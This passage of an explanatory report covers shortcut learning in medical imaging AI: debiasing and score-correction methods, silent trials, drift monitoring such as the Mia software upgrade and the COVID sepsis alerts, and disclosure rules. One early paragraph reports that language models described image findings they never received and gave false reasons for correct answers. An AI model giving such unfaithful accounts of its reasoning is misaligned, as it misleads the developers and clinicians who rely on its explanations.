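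| OpenAI o3 | 77% | 53% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 42% |

The three best models gave the answer that matched the new image about half the time, far more often than a model that ignored images would. Their scores fell by 24 to 33 points, which is an upper estimate of how much of the original scores came from something other than the images. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read, which could explain part of the drop. The test also had only 40 questions, so these figures are uncertain.

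A model's own explanation does not establish which features it relied on. When Gu and colleagues asked models for explanations, the models sometimes described findings in an image they had never received, and sometimes gave false reasons for a correct answer. Developers should test these explanations as they would any other output, and should not use them to list the features a model relies on.

### Testing a current model

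The models in these tests are generations older than those on sale in December 2026, and it is unknown how current models would score on the same questions. Some improvement is likely, because Gu and colleagues found that the newer models they tested did better even under the stricter conditions. But those newer models also guessed when the image was missing, while GPT-4o refused to answer, so more accurate models are not necessarily more cautious. Repeating the tests with the published questions would not settle how much current models have improved, because they have had more opportunity to learn those questions in training.

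A developer needs to test the model on new cases, preferably from the hospital that will use the product. Pairs of cases are especially useful. For each question, such as "Is there a collapsed lung?", the developer finds two patients with similar notes, one with the condition and one without, and counts the pair as correct only if the model answers correctly for both. A model that ignores the image and answers consistently from the text will give both patients the same answer and get no pairs right.

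A test of whether rewording a question changes a language model's answer needs a control, because many models answer the same question differently on different occasions. Asking each question twice in identical words serves this purpose, as a control edit does in an image test. Suppose 6 of 200 answers change when the wording stays the same, and 26 change when the questions are reworded without altering their meaning. Only about 20 of those 26 changes, or 10% of the questions, are due to the wording.

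The control matters even more when testers select questions that a model got right. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* put medical exam questions to 16 language models, then altered only those that each model had answered correctly. This is a sensible way to look for fragile knowledge, but some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses, so a model would get a few of these questions wrong on a second attempt even if nobody changed them.

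Suppliers may also update a general-purpose model while a product built on it is in use. The developer should keep the test cases private, record the exact version that passed, and rerun the tests before accepting a new version.

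## Removing, editing or keeping a feature

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where the care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send them home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

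The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, and the team knew of ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, where they could change the asthma weight by hand.

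### Editing a readable model

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible model to 14,199 patients from the same project. It is an additive model, which computes a risk score by adding up a separate contribution from each input:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Doctors can inspect each f as a curve on a graph. The model also has ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^−score).

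Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%. For an 86-year-old patient, age adds 0.35. If asthma subtracts 0.4 (an invented figure) and all other inputs contribute nothing, the score is −2.25 and the predicted risk is 9.5%. Deleting the asthma term raises the score to −1.85 and the risk to 13.6%. Doctors could also redraw the term so that asthma increases the risk.

The additive model's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that is hard to interpret. Its curves also showed that the earlier caution about the neural networks was justified. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk in the additive model too, probably for the same reason as asthma, and the rules had not revealed either pattern.

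Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, advises developers to keep such variables in the training data and edit the model afterwards. If asthma is left out of training, the model can pick up part of its effect through related inputs such as wheezing, where that effect is harder to notice. He also points out that the asthma term is right for some purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths under current care would get better forecasts by leaving it in.

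*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how a physician and several researchers edited the same pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, so the model gave asthmatic patients an average risk. Their true risk without intensive care is probably higher, but the data cannot show by how much, because most of these patients received that care. The predicted risk also dropped sharply after age 100, so they set it to the level for slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004.

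Accuracy on held-out patients is a poor way to judge such edits. The held-out patients with asthma also received intensive care, so a correct edit may lower the model's accuracy on them.

### Options for models that nobody can read

Developers can't remove a feature from an image model by deleting a single term, as they could with asthma. They can instead change the data, the input, the training, the scores or the setting in which people use the model.

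Better data, such as images with and without the disease from every hospital, removes the cause of the problem. Müller and Berens cite earlier work in which careful selection of images improved performance on outside data, even though it left fewer images. But new data takes time to collect, and some links, such as the one between chest drains and collapsed lungs, exist nearly everywhere.

Dropping an input or masking part of an image takes little work and is easy to check. It works well for a feature with its own column or image area, such as surgical ink beside a mole, but badly when other inputs carry the same information, because the model may rely on those instead. Developers should also change one thing at a time, which Epic did not do when it redesigned its sepsis model.

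Restricting when a model is used doesn't require retraining it. For example, a clinic could keep a mole classifier that reacts to ink and use it only on unmarked skin. This depends on staff following the rule, and it may exclude the patients who most need the classifier.

### Training a model to ignore a feature

The simplest training method is rebalancing. Suppose that 1,000 chest X-rays come from 475 men with fluid around the lungs, 475 women without it, 25 men without it and 25 women with it. If training uses each X-ray from the two small groups 19 times as often as each of the others, sex no longer predicts the diagnosis in the training data. A related method, GroupDRO, gives the most weight during training to whichever group the model currently performs worst on.

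Adversarial removal trains a second classifier to predict the unwanted feature, here sex, from the embedding. At the same time, it changes the embedding to make that classifier fail while keeping the diagnosis predictable. Ideally, the final embedding can no longer be used to predict the patient's sex.

Feature separation keeps the information about sex but puts it in a part of the embedding that the diagnosis doesn't use. Developers split the embedding into two parts and train one to predict the disease and the other to predict sex. They also penalize any statistical relation between the two parts. The methods differ mainly in how they measure this relation. Two common measures are distance correlation, which compares the distances between patients in the two parts, and mutual information, which a separate network has to estimate.

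Müller and Berens compared these methods on chest X-rays and retinal scans. In the X-rays, the patient's sex was a shortcut for diagnosing fluid around the lungs. In the retinal scans, an artificial image filter was a shortcut for detecting deposits called drusen. The shortcut matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images. They then tested the models on images where the shortcut and diagnosis were unrelated, and on images where the link was reversed. The table gives AUROCs, and the training time for the X-ray models.

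| Method | X-rays, no link | X-rays, link reversed | Retina, no link | Retina, link reversed | Minutes (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Separation (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 14 |
| The same with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 3 |
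| Separation (mutual information) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 52 |

The researchers recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation. The combination clearly helped on the retinal scans, but on the X-rays it was not measurably better than rebalancing alone, because results varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between training runs. Developers who have labels for the feature should therefore try rebalancing first.

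Rebalancing left more information about sex in the embedding than the combined method did. A simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the part of the embedding used for diagnosis 67% of the time after rebalancing, compared with 54% after the combined method and 85% after standard training. That information could matter if someone later retrained the last layer on skewed data.

All the methods helped less when the shortcut matched the diagnosis less often. The study dealt with one known shortcut at a time. Its test images came from the same collections as the training images, so it does not show how well the models would perform at a new hospital.

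### Learning from a small clean dataset

Rebalancing is impossible if every patient with the disease has the feature and no other patient does, because there are no exceptions to repeat. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, proposed a method for such cases:

1. Select a small set of images without the shortcut, and train a "teacher" model on it.
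2. Attach small classifiers to several layers of the teacher, so that each layer gives its own estimate of the diagnosis.
3. Train a "student" model on the large, flawed dataset.
4. Penalise the student when the estimates from its layers differ from the teacher's, as well as when its diagnosis is wrong.

A model that has found an easy shortcut tends to become confident in its early layers. The teacher has no shortcut and is less confident in those layers, so training the student to match the teacher discourages it from using one.

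The researchers added a shortcut to every training film that showed a collapsed lung and to no others. The shortcut was either faint noise or a small square, in a fixed or random place. They then tested the models on unaltered films from another hospital. A model trained on unaltered films scored 0.74.

| AUROC at the other hospital | Noise | Square, fixed place | Square, random place |
|---|---|---|---|
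| Standard training | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| CutMix (swaps patches between images) | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Distillation from the teacher | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The student recovered nearly everything the shortcut had cost. Matching only the final output worked much less well than matching the intermediate layers.

However, the comparison gave distillation an advantage. The teacher used a clean fifth of the original data, which the rival methods did not have. Boland and colleagues also did not tune the rivals for these images, and methods such as GroupDRO are sensitive to their settings. GroupDRO did slightly worse than standard training in several of their tests.

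For skin images, a teacher trained on only 56 clean pictures substantially reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut. But the teacher's pictures must be clean, because the student's results became noticeably worse when 5% of the teacher's X-rays showing a collapsed lung contained the noise or the fixed square. All the shortcuts were artificial, so the method still needs testing on real ones, such as chest drains.

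Claims for any new training method deserve some caution. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that independent comparisons have given mixed results, and that standard training matched or beat the specialised methods in some of them.

### Adjusting the scores by group

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that making a model ignore a feature can destroy useful information. Suppose that 75% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain and 25% of the others do. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then guess whether there is a drain and be right 75% of the time. An embedding that reveals nothing about drains therefore cannot fully reveal the diagnosis either. This may be why adversarial removal did worse than rebalancing on the chest X-rays above. The pathology models that lost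 accuracy after repair may also have lost useful information.

Kina and Petersen leave the embedding alone and correct the scores. A normally trained model learns how common the disease is in each group, so it scores patients with drains too high and patients without them too low. The correction puts both groups on the same assumed disease rate:

corrected odds = original odds × (odds at the common rate / odds at the group's training rate)

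Suppose the disease rate in training was 75% with a drain and 25% without, and scores are corrected to a common rate of 50%. A film with a drain scores 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by its group's odds of 3 to 1 gives 4 to 3, or 57%. A film without a drain scores 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Dividing by its group's odds of 1 to 3 gives 2 to 1, or 67%. The film without a drain now ranks higher. In practice, the researchers fitted a correction curve for each group on validation films.

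They tested a standard model on films where the drain was misleading because healthy patients had one and untreated patients with a collapsed lung did not. The correction raised the AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73, which shows that the embedding already contained signs of the disease. On films where the drain agreed with the diagnosis, the AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 because the model could no longer use the shortcut. The correction also worked on two foundation models whose embeddings the researchers could not change. On the misleading films, it raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.64 to 0.90 for the other. Each test set had only 100 films.

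This kind of correction moves all scores within a group up or down but should hardly change their order, so the gain has a limit that the headline figures don't show. In an emergency department where almost nobody has a drain, the AUROC would therefore barely change. The only benefit would be that more untreated patients would cross the alert threshold, which lowering the threshold would also achieve.

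The method also requires each patient's group at the time of use, so a person or a program has to detect the drain first. Equal rates are wrong for a real risk factor, but developers can instead put each group's local rate into the same formula. In the earlier heart failure example, this would lower an older patient's score on an uninformative film from 50% to the correct 20%, provided the disease looks the same in both places.

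### Corrections that did not carry over

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of whether such corrections last, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, published in Nature Medicine in 2024. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks, six training methods and the attributes age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. They tested the models on new X-rays from Boston and on five other collections.

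For each model, they measured how well a probe could predict the attribute from the embedding. They also measured the fairness gap, which for a disease is the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model misses. For the task of recognising films with no abnormality, it is the difference in the share of sick patients the model labels healthy. With standard training, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 reached 30 percentage points.

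Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising normal films, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. This fits the idea that the models used these attributes as shortcuts, although a correlation across models cannot prove it.

The corrections worked at the training hospital. In detecting an enlarged heart, standard models had a gap of about 20 points between age groups, and methods such as GroupDRO and adversarial removal nearly closed it with a similar AUROC. However, in recognising normal films, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched the true rates.

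Overall accuracy carried over well to other hospitals, but fairness often did not. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98 to −0.50. It was only weakly positive in three combinations and negative in five, where models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

Moving a model to a new setting can harm one group more than another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Stanford, where it was equally likely to call sick men and sick women healthy. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

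To find out which models carried over better to other sites, the researchers kept only those with good overall accuracy in Boston and compared ways of choosing among them using Boston data alone. Choosing the model whose embedding revealed least about the attribute gave smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial removal did best. The reported p-values for these results are extremely small, but they probably come from repeatedly resampling the same 42 test combinations, which would make the results look more certain than they are. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton describes adversarial methods as slightly better than those that focus on the worst-served group.

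Yang and colleagues compared fairness gaps among models that were already accurate. The benchmark by Müller and Berens, where adversarial removal did poorly on X-rays, instead measured accuracy after training on an extreme link between sex and disease. This difference can explain why the results seem to conflict, since removing a feature reduces accuracy less when its link with the disease is weak.

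Later studies have mostly worked on the embeddings of existing foundation models. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) reports that an adversarial method removed age and sex from embeddings of CT scans without reducing performance, but warns that the effect may vary with the type of image and the task. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) removed only the demographic information that a linear probe can read, and more flexible probes could still recover some demographic information. Developers who claim to have removed an attribute should therefore say which probe they used to check. The pattern of fairness gaps also differed between the study's two X-ray collections, so a hospital should measure the gaps in its own patients whatever the developer reports.

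### Deciding what to do

Whether to remove, edit or keep a feature usually depends on three questions. Is the feature a cause or sign of the disease, or is it only correlated with it? Will that relationship be the same at the new site? Is the feature available when the doctor has to decide, and is it unaffected by that decision? Yang and colleagues add that when an attribute such as race is a proxy for something else, such as poverty, the people deploying the model should decide whether the model may use that attribute.

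| Cause or sign of the disease? | Same link at the new site? | Available at the decision? | Choice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep it | Age in a brain-scan model for Alzheimer's disease |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep it and adjust the scores to local disease rates | Age, where fewer older patients have heart failure than in training |
| Yes, but treatment hides its effect | No, if the model changes who gets treatment | Yes | Keep it during training, then edit the model | Asthma in pneumonia |
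| Yes | Yes or no | No | Drop it and retrain, or run the model later | A blood result that arrives after the decision |
| No | Yes | Yes | Keep it only if it tells doctors something new, and monitor the link | A portable scanner used for the sickest patients |
| No | No | Yes | Collect better data, rebalance or mask; otherwise adjust scores by group or restrict use | A hospital's lettering on X-rays |
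| No | Yes or no | No | Drop it and retrain | Antibiotic orders in an early warning for sepsis |

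## Local trials and monitoring after release

Before staff rely on a model, the hospital should check whether the model's accuracy on local patients matches the forecast. Hospitals usually do this with a silent trial, in which the model scores patients as they arrive but staff do not see the scores. A bad model therefore harms nobody during the trial, and its alerts cannot influence the diagnoses that the hospital uses to judge it.

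*The silent trial* describes a research model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, when it ran silently on new patients. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

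*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most of them reported measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what doctors at the site established about the patients. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials, but Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international project called CANAIRI is writing some.

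### How many cases each group needs

The groups to sample are defined by the features, identified in the earlier work, that the model uses and that differ between the training data and the new site. For the collapsed-lung detector, these would be films with and without a drain, from each scanner and from each department.

Each group needs enough patients with the disease to give a useful estimate of sensitivity. For a 95% confidence interval, the approximate number is

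cases needed = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected sensitivity and m is the acceptable margin of error. The forecast sensitivity for patients without a drain was 60%. To measure it to within 10 percentage points, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01, or about 93 confirmed collapsed lungs without a drain. If 2% of the emergency department's films show a collapsed lung and 90% of those patients have no drain, that means about 5,200 films. A department that takes 50 films a day would need three and a half months. Halving the margin would take four times as long.

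Those 5,200 films would include only about ten collapsed lungs with a drain, so the hospital would have to add stored films to measure that group. It also has to look for missed cases, because if radiologists check only the flagged films, they can calculate the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity. They can estimate sensitivity by also checking a random sample of unflagged films in each group and giving those films more weight to account for the unchecked ones.

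Real trials often have too few cases to measure a model's performance reliably in subgroups. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, ran a mammography product called Mia silently for eight months at the South Birmingham screening service. They recorded useful features, including age, breast density and the maker of the mammography machine. But the human readers recalled 416 women in that time, and 78 of them had cancer. Four equal groups would have about 20 cancers each, so a measured sensitivity of 85% in one group would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

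A silent trial is also the time to set the alert threshold, because the right threshold can differ widely between hospitals, as it did for Epic's second sepsis model. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial in which results from the silent phase helped staff choose the product's settings and write its safety documents.

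### What to track once the model is live

Changes in the inputs usually give the earliest warning. Each week, the hospital can count how many films show a drain and which scanner and software version produced them. Image files record many scanner settings automatically. For mammograms, *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven acquisition parameters, including machine version, compression force and breast thickness.

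The hospital should also track the share of patients the model flags and the spread of its scores. The scores depend on every feature the model uses, including ones nobody has listed, but a change in scores doesn't show what caused it.

Comparing a model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses measures its accuracy directly, but the diagnoses come late. Some cancers missed at breast screening are found only years afterwards. The number of recorded diagnoses can also change for reasons unrelated to patients' health. Finlayson and colleagues note that recorded cases of severe sepsis in the United States rose 2.8-fold almost immediately when the government introduced new codes and payment categories.

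Feature rates are quick to collect, but monitoring them produces false alarms. Suppose a department takes 400 films a week and 10% normally show a drain. By chance alone, the weekly rate will fall outside 7.1% to 12.9% about one week in twenty, so a hospital that tracks 20 such rates with these limits should expect one false alarm a week. Wider limits of three standard deviations, here 5.5% to 14.5%, would reduce that to about three a year, but a real fall to 6% would then often go unnoticed in any single week. Pooling four weeks of films narrows the three-standard-deviation limits to between 7.8% and 12.2%, so the fall would show up, though up to a month late.

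An alarm can also correctly detect a change in a feature that is irrelevant to the model. For example, a rise in the share of women matters little if tests have shown that the model does not use sex. Even when the model does use a feature, such as a chest drain, the feature's rate across all films is enough to update only part of the forecast, because sensitivity depends on how common drains are among patients with a collapsed lung.

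### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

Researchers in north-east Scotland tested Mia on 55,916 screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. They used stored images, so Mia did not affect anyone's care. At the threshold its maker had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. As with Google's system in London, Mia ranked the examinations well (its AUROC was 0.95), but its threshold was wrong. The maker had calibrated it on an older mammography machine from the same manufacturer, not the one used in Scotland.

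The maker then used some of the Scottish images to set a local threshold. This also revealed that Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the five machines, at different times. Mia itself had not changed, but the image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
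| Mia, with one local threshold | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The staggered dates are good evidence that the upgrade was responsible, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at the same time. Nobody identified which property of the images affected Mia. The upgrade changed several things at once, and the human readers did about as well after it as before.

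With a separate threshold for each version of the screening machines' software, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and found 277 of 303 cancers. The first reader recalled 5.4% and found 261. Setting the threshold for the second version required images of confirmed cancers, and there were so few from the upgraded machines that the researchers had to supply 35 more.

Simple monitoring would have detected the jump in recall rate quickly. If a machine screens 100 women a week and Mia normally recalls 11% of them, alarm limits set three standard deviations either side of that rate run from about 2% to 20%. The lowest monthly rate after the upgrade was 23.8%, so an alarm would probably have followed within the first week or two. With a log of software versions, staff would have found the cause the same day.

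### Correcting the scores without diagnoses

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed a correction that needs no confirmed cancers. The team included staff of Mia's maker, Kheiron. The method works separately for each machine:

1. Collect the model's scores from a period when the threshold was right, ideally for at least 1,000 patients.
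2. Collect its scores for 250 to 500 patients after the change.
3. For each new score, find its rank among the new scores.
4. Replace it with the score that held the same rank in the earlier period.

Suppose 90% of patients scored below 0.30 before an upgrade and 90% score below 0.50 after it. Converting a new score of 0.50 to 0.30, and other scores in the same way, makes the old threshold work again.

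The researchers trained their own model, set its threshold on images from one manufacturer's machines and tested it on images from three other manufacturers' machines. They report sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. For one of these three manufacturers, the correction raised this figure from 0.30 to 0.65. For the other two, the figure hardly changed, at about 0.60 and 0.64, but the correction restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. The researchers also sharpened images to imitate a software upgrade, and the correction soon restored the balance using the previous two weeks of scores. They did not try the correction on the Scottish images.

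The correction keeps patients from one machine in the same order, so it cannot repair a model that has become worse at ranking them. It also assumes that the disease is as common as before. If the disease has become more common, the correction will lower patients' scores and hide the increase. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against applying it automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown, and suggest waiting a few days so that a person can look for other explanations.

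### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted how often scores from Epic's first sepsis model crossed a threshold of 6 in four health systems in the spring of 2020, with at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
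|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients. That explains only part of the rise in the share. Even if none of the departed patients had ever set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients.

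It is unclear whether those alerts were false. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the alerts at the University of Michigan "spurious" and attributes them to the changed meaning of a fever. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that the remaining patients were more seriously ill. Reviewing the records of 100 alerts from before the pandemic and 100 from during it would have helped settle this. A correction that matched the scores to those of earlier weeks would have cut the 1,363 daily alerts to about 620, whether or not the extra patients had sepsis.

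Nurses at Michigan said the volume of alerts felt untenable, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. It had good reason to do so before anyone knew whether the alerts were accurate, because even accurate alerts do little good if staff cannot respond to them. A count of alerts could have prompted a review sooner, since the share of patients with an alert across the 24 hospitals had already reached 15% by the third week.

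### Who should be able to stop a model

At Michigan, nurses raised the problem and a committee responsible for clinical AI switched the alerts off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends this division of work, in which clinicians report outputs that clash with their own judgement and the committee acknowledges and investigates their reports. The committee should also hear in advance about new scanners, record software, laboratory tests and standard order sets, because clinicians may not notice a change made elsewhere in the hospital.

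A committee may take days to meet, so someone on duty should have the authority to hide a model's output immediately, and the committee can decide when to restore it. The model can keep scoring silently to give the committee data for that decision. Staff also need to know how to work without the model, especially if it sets the order in which they read films. Little is known about how well hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, found that many publications call for clear ownership, reporting channels and rules for retiring models, but few show how organisations handle these in practice.

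### What developers have to disclose

A hospital can monitor a feature only if it knows the model might use that feature, and in late 2026 the rules guarantee little of that information.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI products as medical devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime recommends that developers describe a model's inputs, its training data, its performance in different patient groups and their plans for monitoring it. Such guidance does not bind companies, even when final. An FDA agenda lists the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority documents. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's plans for the 2027 fiscal year included AI guidance. The agency is also seeking comments (FDA, 2026) on how to regulate devices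 based on generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

The rules for planned updates are further along, since FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final. When a developer applies for authorisation, it can describe future changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency has approved the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could include, for example, setting a new threshold for each version of mammography software.

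Many alerts built into record systems never go through FDA review. Information about these alerts came mainly from disclosures required by the health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Since January 2025, certified record software that offered a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes" covering the tool's funding, intended use, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label. The rule's minimum list of inputs centred on attributes such as race, sex and age, so a developer could have complied without mentioning antibiotic orders.

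ONC is now repealing the requirement. It proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropping the model cards (ONC). The final rule, released in October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still eliminates the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Its main effective date is 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, and some parts take effect on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). Hospitals that want the information after that will have to ask for it in their contracts.

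The European Union's AI Act goes further, but an amendment has postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires the instructions for these systems to state the expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups, the input data and the training data. Other articles require suppliers to monitor their systems after sale. The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

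### Recalls and incident reports

Official records of a failure seldom contain enough detail to trace it to a feature the model relied on. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, a category that does not distinguish a shortcut from an ordinary programming mistake.

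*More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classified 266 safety reports about machine-learning devices in an FDA database. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events. This supports monitoring the inputs, but the category is broad and could include anything from a blurred image to a change in the patient population.

Failures caused by a feature are also unlikely to reach these databases. A doctor who learns that a detector missed one collapsed lung has no reason to suspect that it did so because the patient had no drain, since every detector misses some. The pattern appears only when someone compares many cases with and without a drain. In Scotland, no single recall would have looked like a malfunction, and the researchers found the cause only because each image file recorded the software version. A hospital should therefore store, for every case, the score,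 the threshold, the versions of the model and the scanner software, the features it is tracking and, later, the confirmed diagnosis.

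## Failures that knowledge of features does not predict

A detector may still fail at a hospital even when its developer has identified every feature it uses and the hospital has a good forecast of its accuracy. The installed version may come from a different training run than the one the developer tested. Some patients' images may never reach the detector, and staff may misuse or ignore its output.

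### Equal scores, different features

Training a neural network starts from random internal numbers, so two runs with the same code and data produce different networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may behave differently on data from other sources, and the developer cannot tell from internal validation how the model from a given run will behave there.

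The researchers trained ten copies of a Google model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random starting numbers for the last stage of training. On a type of camera missing from the training data, the AUROC varied more between copies than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 test images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the smaller number did not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly accurate probabilities on every familiar camera but clearly different ones on the new camera, so a threshold that suited one copy might not have suited the other.

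Ten copies of a skin model gave weaker evidence. The copies differed in accuracy by more than chance would readily explain on only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03). One such result in four tests is not very surprising, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

The clearest example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using three network designs with five random starts each. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a combined measure of sensitivity and positive predictive value. The researchers then moved the entries in the test records to a different time of day, and in a second experiment they also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Both changes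 mainly alter what the records show about hospital routine, but they also remove some medical information.

Performance fell, and the copies' scores spread further apart. Two copies differed only in their random start, but one reacted far more strongly than the other, and most of the decisions that changed were for different patients or times in each copy. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time of day did equally well on held-out data, so the model did not need it.

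An audit of one training run is a better guide to other runs when a shortcut adds accuracy that the real signs of disease in the image cannot. Surgical ink in skin photographs can be such a shortcut. If doctors decide which moles to mark using information that is not in the photograph, the ink improves accuracy on the training data, so training favors learning it in every run.

The collapsed-lung detector shows how much the choice of run can matter. Suppose two training runs produce these invented results:

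| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity with a drain | 95% | 90% |
| Sensitivity without a drain | 60% | 80% |
| Training hospital, where 80% of collapsed lungs have a drain | 88% | 88% |
| Forecast for an emergency department, where 10% have one | 63.5% | 81% |

Neither run looks better on the training hospital's overall figure. A forecast based on an audit of run A would be 17.5 points too low for run B.

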